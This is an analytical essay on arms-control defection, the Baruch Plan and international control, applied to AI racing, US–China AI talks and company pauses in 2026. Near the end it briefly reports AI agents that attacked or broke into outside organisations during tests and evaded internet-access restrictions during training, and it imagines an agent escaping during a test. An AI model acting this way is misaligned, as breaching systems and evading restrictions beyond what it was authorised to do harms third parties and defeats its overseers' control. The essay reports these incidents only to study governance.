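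Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, not from the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 Yeltsin ordered the work to stop. The main military laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors, and the American government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

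#### What the violation brought

The Soviet Union gained no visible strategic advantage from its biological weapons. It could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so they gave it no leverage in peacetime. They might have been useful in a war, and a surprise attack on unprepared countries could have been devastating. But the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons for a war on that scale. Adding biological weapons to that arsenal took decades of spending and led to the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

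The United States did not restart its own programme when it became suspicious in 1979 or when Pasechnik confirmed the violation. Its reasons for stopping had never depended much on Soviet restraint. Officers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. American leaders also did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This was close to the "Safe Harmony" case in the game described earlier, in which holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races.

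The American renunciation and the convention both survived the Soviet violation, and more than 180 countries now belong to the convention. But neither the renunciation nor the convention had prevented the Soviet Union from breaking the ban.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States and Britain agreed to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. President Dwight Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and none of the three tested for almost three years, although they had signed no treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, and promised only to give notice first.

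France had not joined the testing pause and had no bomb when it began. It tested its first one in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. The explosion was more than four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and France carried out three more tests there by April 1961. France wanted a place among the nuclear powers and a deterrent that did not depend on Washington, and it gained both. The three countries observing the pause protested or ignored the tests, but none of them resumed testing in response.

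The Soviet Union complained that France was testing on behalf of its NATO allies, and warned in 1961 that this could force it to resume testing. Some French results might have reached Washington. But France was repeating work the Americans had done years earlier, so the complaint looks more like an excuse prepared in advance than a real grievance.

#### The Soviet return to testing

On 10 July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists to prepare for new nuclear tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note saying that testing would mainly benefit the United States. Khrushchev told him in front of the others to leave politics to politicians. The Berlin crisis was reaching its height, the generals wanted to try new designs, and a series of huge explosions would make the Soviet Union look strong when the United States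 had a large lead in missiles.

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later, the day that leaders of non-aligned countries met in Belgrade. The breach was therefore public almost immediately. American instruments could also detect the explosions and their airborne radioactive debris.

President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. Khrushchev rejected it, and on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, the United States tested a bomb underground in Nevada. The United States was much less ready for atmospheric tests, which give better information about large weapons, and did not begin them until April 1962.

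The Soviet Union gained a head start of almost eight months. It carried out more than 50 tests in 1961, against about ten American ones, and on 30 October it exploded the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons. But the advantage didn't last. In 1962 the United States tested 96 times and the Soviet Union 79. Including a few British and French tests, the year's total was the highest ever. Sakharov had not been entirely right, since the Soviet designers learned a great deal, but the tests did not frighten the West out of Berlin.

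The size of the head start depended on how long each side had prepared, secretly or openly. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted a new test ban in 1963 on the condition that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, which meant the next violator could expect to gain less from breaking the ban.

#### What replaced the moratorium

The breach ended the moratorium, but interest in limiting nuclear tests survived. Radioactive fallout alarmed the public in many countries, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for an agreement. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

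The Partial Test Ban Treaty still allows underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Tests everywhere else are easy to detect from a distance, so each side could check the other's behaviour without inspections on its territory. The treaty was therefore narrower than the earlier moratorium but much harder to break secretly.

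France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The three original members, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, kept to the treaty anyway. It limited them less than the word "ban" suggests, because it allowed underground tests. Roughly three-quarters of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests have taken place underground, and the arms race continued for decades.

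### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear facilities, found evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *More Than A Decade of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Tensions* explains. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a deal with the United States the next year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

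The deal broke down in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which the North Koreans later denied. The United States and its allies stopped the oil in November, and in December North Korea began to remove monitoring equipment from its Yongbyon plant, according to a chronology by RFE/RL. It sent the inspectors home at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

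The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day, because it had already given the rest in 1993. The members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

North Korea's defection was mostly public. It had cheated in secret while it was a member, but inspectors caught part of that, and it announced all the later steps. It declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one in October 2006, after which the Security Council banned its missile and nuclear activities (The Japan Times, *Major events linked to Pyongyang's pursuit of ICBMs*, 2012). The test came 45 months after North Korea withdrew, and the explosion was weak, probably less than a twentieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

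#### What the bomb gave North Korea

North Korea's arsenal has grown a great deal since then. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the country had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. The South Korean government puts the number of warheads at 80 to 120, while Trump recently said 57, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Seoul estimates North Korea has 120 nuclear warheads*.

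North Korea's nuclear arsenal has made invading the country much more dangerous. It probably also helped Kim Jong Un get three meetings with Trump in 2018 and 2019. No earlier North Korean leader had met a serving American president. But Kim did not get sanctions lifted, and American troops remain in South Korea. Even before 2006, North Korea could deter an attack because its artillery could hit Seoul, so it is hard to measure how much the bomb has added to the country's safety.

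North Korea has also slowly gained diplomatic ground. When the NPT's members reviewed the treaty in May 2026, their first drafts included a passage expressing concern about North Korea's weapons. Negotiators later removed it, along with every mention of ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Governments may eventually stop mentioning a violation once they have given up hope of reversing it.

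#### Why its neighbours did not follow

North Korea was the last of today's nine nuclear-armed countries to get the bomb. No other country has followed in the twenty years since its first test, although Japan and South Korea have the money and technical skill to do so. Each relies on an American promise to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. That promise protected them fairly well against North Korea, because its arsenal was tiny and American missiles could destroy the country. Building a bomb would have put either country's alliance with the United States at risk, and could have brought sanctions on an economy that depended on trade far more than North Korea's did.

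The slow pace of the defection also helped. Washington had almost four years to reassure its allies before the first test, and more than a decade after that before North Korea had a missile that could reach the American mainland.

This restraint is weaker than the small number of nuclear states suggests. In recent polls, around 70 per cent of South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons. Now that a North Korean missile could threaten an American city, they have more reason to worry that an American president would hesitate to risk Los Angeles for Seoul. In 2023 South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and in return received a larger role in planning for the use of American nuclear weapons. Its restraint seems to depend at least as much on what the United States offers as on the treaty.

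#### The treaty in late 2026

The NPT has 191 parties if North Korea is included. *UN Conference to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (The Indian Express) reports that the May 2026 review conference was nevertheless the third in a row to end without an agreed document, with the United States and Iran in dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because each of the three broke down over a single dispute of this kind.

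The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found that the members had remained divided since the conference over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The failed reviews don't change anyone's legal obligations, but they make it harder for the members to respond together to the next violation.

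Iran may be the next country to withdraw from the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes the debate there after this year's American and Israeli attacks. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian wants his country to stay in the treaty. In an article summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*, he argues that leaving to build a bomb could invite further attacks before Iran had a credible deterrent. North Korea faced the same risk after it withdrew, but its artillery could have inflicted heavy losses in response to an attack.

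### Why some defections spread and others do not

| Case | Who went ahead | Gain | How others learned | Did restraint survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939 | Joliot's group, which had never agreed to wait | Priority and a short lead in reactor research | He told them and published | No, but American physicists restored secrecy in 1940 |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Soviet Union, in secret | No visible strategic gain | A leak in 1979, a defector in 1989 | Yes, among most members |
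| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | France from outside, then the Soviet Union | France got a bomb; the Soviet Union got a head start of months | Announcements and detection | It survived the French tests but not the Soviet ones |
| NPT, 2003–2006 | North Korea | A stronger deterrent, at the price of sanctions | Inspections, then announcements | Yes, though under strain |

The size of a breach mattered less in these cases than how it changed the value of restraint for everyone else. The 1939 plan collapsed because of one laboratory. Once Joliot had published, Columbia would have gained almost nothing by keeping its own results secret. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it left other countries' restraint largely intact. The United States could do without biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union had them.

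The test moratorium gives the clearest comparison because the same governments faced two breaches under the same informal promise. Four French tests did not change the balance between Washington and Moscow, so both could ignore them, but the Soviet series might have changed it within months. A defector is therefore most damaging when it is a close rival and gains directly at the others' expense.

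Whether a breach can be undone also matters. German physicists could not unlearn what they had read in the April paper, although Szilard and Breit could still keep later discoveries secret. A government that has resumed testing can stop again, as the Soviet Union did with atmospheric tests after 1962.

The two agreements that survived offer only limited reassurance. In both cases, the United States already had nuclear weapons that could deter the defector from attacking it or its allies. A technology that defeated those deterrents would remove the main reason other countries could safely hold back. They would then be in a position closer to Kennedy's in 1961, except that they might not be able to catch up.

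#### The cases nobody has found

These four cases are known because someone revealed them. Three of the parties that broke restraint announced what they were doing. The fourth hid its programme for seventeen years, and foreign governments might have learned its size much later if Pasechnik had not defected. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret before it joined the NPT, dismantled them, and told the world only in 1993.

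The small number of known violations is poor evidence that violations are rare, because nobody knows how likely outsiders are to uncover a secret programme. If they have a 5 per cent chance each year, 42 per cent of such programmes would still be hidden after seventeen years, or about seven for every ten discovered. If the chance is only 2 per cent a year, 71 per cent would still be hidden, more than twice as many as had been discovered.

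These four cases could also make restraint seem to fail more often than it does. Each was included because one party broke restraint, so together they can't show how often that happens. Countries that considered a weapon and decided against it leave less evidence, especially if they never started a programme.

The missing cases probably distort estimates of danger more than estimates of leverage, because a weapon that stays secret is unlikely to have won many concessions. But a secret programme can still have an accident, and outsiders may never learn the cause, as nearly happened at Sverdlovsk.

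## Attempts to share or renounce the advantage by agreement

Most of the agreements in the last section restricted something that each state might still have wanted. An agreement can also weaken the reason for racing by making it matter less who comes first. Rivals can promise that the winner will share its gains, or they can develop the technology together so that none of them gets it alone. They can also all renounce it, which leaves nothing to win as long as everyone complies.

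Countries can easily promise to share the advantage, but such promises are hard to rely on. In the example from the RAND model, coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which gains it 16 before subtracting the harm from the extra danger. If the winner must give 25 to the loser, first place is worth 75 and second place 45, so speeding up gains only 6 on the same basis.

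But the country that speeds up may not intend to share. It then gets 100 if it wins and 20 if it loses, since its rival is unlikely to share with a cheat, and its gain from speeding up is back at 16. This is again Fearon's commitment problem, because the promise reduces the temptation only if it binds a country that has already broken the rules and may by then have the technology.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that an AI company could commit in advance to distributing all its profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, to humanity at large. The company would give up little by promising this early, because it would probably never earn that much. A court could enforce the promise against an ordinary company, but could hardly do so against one that dominated everybody else.

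Joint ownership tries to avoid the problem by putting the technology under shared control before anyone has won the race. It also leaves a defector less to gain than a mutual ban does, because the defector has to overtake a joint project that is still working. The first party to break a ban may have the technology alone for years. But a joint project does build the dangerous technology, and somebody has to host it.

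### The American plan of 1946

The most serious attempt at joint ownership began three months after Hiroshima, when the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed that December to a United Nations commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect complying states against violations by others. The work was to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next.

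The American proposal came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did most to shape it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report's basic philosophy came from Bush and Conant, who had expected the American lead to be short. They thought that once it ended, only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could make anyone secure.

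Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or manage everything dangerous, from the uranium mines onwards. They thought inspection alone wouldn't be enough, because a country with its own reactors and uranium plants is already part of the way to a bomb, and an inspector would have to guess what it intended to do with them. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* says their report did not propose to outlaw nuclear weapons. The Authority would be the sole owner of the technology and would develop its peaceful uses for everyone.

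Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority. He said its main attraction was that any dangerous plant in other hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal", since nobody else could lawfully run one. Countries could still use research reactors and make radioactive tracers under licence. Only the Authority would research atomic explosives, because it had to know more than any potential cheat.

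Two of Baruch's demands caused most of the trouble. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, which ranged from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He also wanted no veto in these cases. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could have vetoed its own punishment.

His reason was that there might be little time. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Sharing the benefits of atomic energy meant putting plants in several countries, which would have shortened the time a country needed to build a bomb after breaking the agreement. The plan depended on that time being long.

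Baruch's other demand was that the control system be working and the punishments be in place before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its know-how. The United States would release information in stages, and even this was subject to its "constitutional processes", which in practice meant that the Senate could refuse.

### The Soviet order and the vote

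Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made a counter-proposal that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons. Within three months of its taking effect, they would destroy any existing bombs, which only the United States had. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. International controls could come later, and the veto would stay.

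The commission argued for the rest of the year. On 30 December, ten of its twelve members voted for a report to the Security Council that followed the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history of the Manhattan Project, dates the vote to 31 December and gives the official Soviet objection, that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

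The Soviet Union could count on only one ally on the twelve-member commission, which also helps explain why it insisted on its veto. Without it, the Soviet Union would have depended on the good will of countries that mostly sided with the United States. Further debate changed nothing, and the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948.

### The problem of moving first

Washington and Moscow could both have preferred a finished system of control to an arms race and still have rejected each other's terms. Whichever side moved first would have risked the other not following.

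| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The Soviet Union opens its territory and gives up control of its mines and plants | The United States destroys its bombs |
| **Later** | The United States destroys its bombs and shares its know-how | The parties work out international controls |
| **If the process stops halfway** | The United States still has the bomb and knows where the Soviet plants are | The Soviet Union can go on building one in secret |

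The United States and the Soviet Union did not face equal risks. If the United States had destroyed its nine bombs and then changed its mind, it could probably have replaced them in a year or two, because it would still have had the scientists and, unless it had also dismantled them, the factories. The Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its laboratories once it had revealed them. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made a similar point to Truman in July 1946, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to play both at the start.

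Wallace's argument is easier to accept now than it was then, because nobody in Washington knew that the Soviet bomb was three years away and that the United States therefore had time to recover from a mistake.

Splitting the transition into small steps can reduce the risk. If each side gives up something worth 100 in ten alternating steps, the side that goes first never has more than 10 at stake. This works well in a trust dilemma, because both sides want to reach the end and a small step lets each side find out, at little risk, whether the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, whoever moves second would do better to refuse the last step. The other side can foresee this and so refuses the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to the first.

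Some concessions, such as revealing the location of a secret laboratory, also can't be made in stages, whereas a government can destroy its bombs one at a time.

The order in which the sides make concessions matters less when they are giving up the same thing. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could all stop nuclear testing within about a week of each other, because each had been testing and could see whether the others had stopped. In 1946 the United States would have had to give up bombs and the Soviet Union secrecy, and there was no obvious way to decide how much of one was worth how much of the other.

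### Whether better terms could have worked

Arguably, no version of the plan could have succeeded. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch spoke. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Any effective control would also have required letting foreigners travel freely around one of the most closed countries in the world.

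The United States was hardly more flexible. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one. He told Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm against it. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act. The act stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, so Congress was unlikely to hand everything to an Authority with Soviet members.

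Some of the obstacles, however, were unnecessary. Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked Baruch's demand to remove the veto over punishments. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war, and no voting rule would have decided whether that happened. The United States could therefore have dropped the demand without losing much, and doing so would have removed a Soviet excuse. The American tests were also poorly timed. The United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty warships at Bikini Atoll seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

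In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed that the United States start with a smaller step and approach Moscow directly. It would offer to stop making bombs and lock away the few it had if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. The United States would have given up little, because its only serious rival was years behind, and it could have withdrawn the offer. But it had no way to check that Soviet work had stopped, and Truman never made the offer.

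Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), a history sympathetic to Moscow, blames the plan's failure on American hopes of a long monopoly. Some Americans did hope for one, but Bush and Conant expected the monopoly to be short, which was a reason to trade the lead away while it was still worth something.

The Soviet archives don't show whether a better offer would have succeeded. Most of the newly released papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* date from the last three months of 1946. By then Stalin knew about Baruch's terms and the Bikini tests, so the papers are better evidence of how he responded to that offer than of how he would have responded to Stimson's. He seems very unlikely to have accepted foreign ownership of his uranium mines on any terms, but a partial freeze or a less hostile start to the arms race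 is harder to rule out.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when people see a technology as dangerous enough, but that this support may be shallow and partly cynical. A government that doesn't expect agreement can still negotiate so that the other side gets blamed for the failure.

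### Joint projects for AI

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something close to Baruch's Authority in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, though companies could continue to make narrower systems. The members would share the benefits fairly, so coming first would matter little among them.

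Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis say they do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible, so their proposal describes the final arrangement but not how to reach it. The difficulty is the same as in 1946. If the leading companies stop before the consortium is ready, the first one to break the moratorium will have no competitors. If they keep going until it is ready, the consortium will start out behind them, with little authority to tell them to stop. It might avoid this by taking over their staff and computers, but then the country where most of these are located would have to give up its lead on the first day.

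*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, draws on the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave an American company, Comsat, about 61 per cent of the votes and the job of running the system. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped any member's share of the votes at 40 per cent. The United States kept control while it was far ahead and gave some up as the other members caught up, and those members gained the use of satellites years before they could have launched their own.

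An AI project on this pattern would require much less of the leader at the start. Gromyko asked the United States, as the leader, to take the risk, whereas here the members who join early would take it by trusting that the later terms will be fair. Intelsat's early members were trusting an ally, though, and the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AI project without China might end wasteful competition among allies, but it would also combine their strengths, which could leave China further behind. The earlier models suggest that a laggard further behind may be more tempted to gamble.

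The location of the machines would matter in either design. Baruch wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread around the world. Spreading out data centres would protect an AI project less well, because a country that seized a fifth of them would have a fifth of the computing power but perhaps a complete copy of the model. Keeping the model in one or two places would be safer, if the other members could accept that those places were in somebody else's country. For now, American policy is moving away from this kind of sharing. On 20 November 2026 Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ.

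### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first dialogue on AI under Trump shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Trump ruled out "putting on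 brakes".

The announcement did not explain most of how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. He thought an obvious example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

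Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. An American agent that escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network would look much like an American attack, and an early call might persuade Beijing that it was not one. But the channel does not reduce the winner's advantage, and both countries can use it while racing as fast as they like. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

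In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country loses little by sharing these practices, because a rival's safer model is also safer for everyone else, though some tests of dangerous abilities might help a rival develop them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from the site ChinaTechNews, notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

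#### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Bessent afterwards described an agreement on human involvement in major military decisions. Xi's recorded remarks did not go that far. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

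Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The article also asks what would count as human involvement, since a commander might approve a whole operation once or might have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

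Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers more kinds of operation. Both promises are fairly easy for leaders to make, since few want to hand their most important decisions to a machine. They also restrict only how a military uses AI, leaving each country free to develop it.

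As of late November 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced any limit on AI development, and the two had not agreed to pause it or to cap the computing power used to train a model. The "joint guardrails" that Trump promised on his return might eventually include such limits. His next chance to discuss them with Xi is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which he says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

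The chip dispute gives some idea of how a larger bargain might go. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule violated the two leaders' agreement and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other important minerals. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Much is at stake, since an American think tank had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027.

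China has kept its side of a trade truce despite what it regards as a breach, which is mildly encouraging. But export curbs suit such a truce unusually well, because either country can reimpose them in a day. An AI agreement would involve concessions that are harder to reverse.

In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says the United States and China might begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. This is the staged approach of 1946 with much smaller stakes. Keeping a promise to buy soybeans may improve the mood, but it doesn't show that a country would give up a decisive military advantage.

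### Pauses that did not depend on rivals

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

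OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

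Neither company made these pauses conditional on what its competitors did. A model that breaks into other people's computers can bring its maker lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and a rival's progress doesn't make the model any safer to use. The companies were like a state that does better to pause even if its rival races. Their pauses show that a close race does not force a company to ignore every danger. But they are poor evidence that a company would give up first place to avoid a danger it shares with everyone, because each pause responded to a particular fault and the company expected to resume the work.

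### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

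There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, as the five-developer example showed. But if two companies a few months apart both adopt this rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. The rule therefore restrains only a company that is far ahead, although the danger is greatest in a close race, according to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

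OpenAI has an older pledge with the opposite condition. In its 2018 Charter, it promises that if another safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is a remarkable offer for a company to make, because it would mean giving up the race when AGI was close, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project met the conditions.

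In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators regardless of what anyone else did, but made no such commitment on pace.

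OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg instead pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. That would be true if every company delayed dangerous models voluntarily, but a company decides how much risk to accept by weighing its own losses, and a disaster would also harm people who don't own its shares.

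Competing companies that agree to slow down by delaying their products may break antitrust law unless a government gives them permission. An agreement among American companies alone also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, the rivals that American officials worry about most.

The evaluators might nevertheless do more than find faults in a model. A company willing to pause if its competitor does needs someone other than the competitor to confirm that the work has stopped, and an outsider working in the competitor's offices is well placed to know.

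## Detecting a breach and responding in time

An agreement to hold back a technology can survive a breach if the other parties notice it and act before the violator has what it wants. That gives a simple condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a violator needs 12 months to build a forbidden weapon. Inspectors come every three months, so a violator who starts just after a visit can go undetected for up to three months. Governments then take four months to agree on what the inspectors saw, and their response takes six months to work. The whole process can take as long as 13 months, by which time the violator has had the weapon for a month. Monthly inspections would cut this to 11 months, and so would deciding two months faster, because a month saved at any stage has the same effect.

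Inspectors can also miss a breach. With four months for the decision and six for the response, they have to find it within two months. If they visit monthly and have an even chance of detecting it each time, their chance of finding it in time is only 75 per cent.

### The nuclear inspectors' deadlines

The IAEA sets itself deadlines for noticing that a country has diverted enough material for one bomb, which it counts as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadlines depend on how long the material would take to turn into bomb parts:

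| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Even if the agency met every goal, governments would have little or no time to respond. With metal, inspectors could meet their deadline and still discover the breach three weeks after the bomb parts were finished. The goals make sense as a way to deter cheating by making discovery likely, but preventing a bomb also requires keeping countries away from the materials in the top row.

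### Iran's breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to give other countries more time to respond to a breach. Before the talks, the American government estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, though building the bomb itself would take longer. The agreement cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 and made Iran give up nearly all its enriched uranium, which raised the estimate to about a year.

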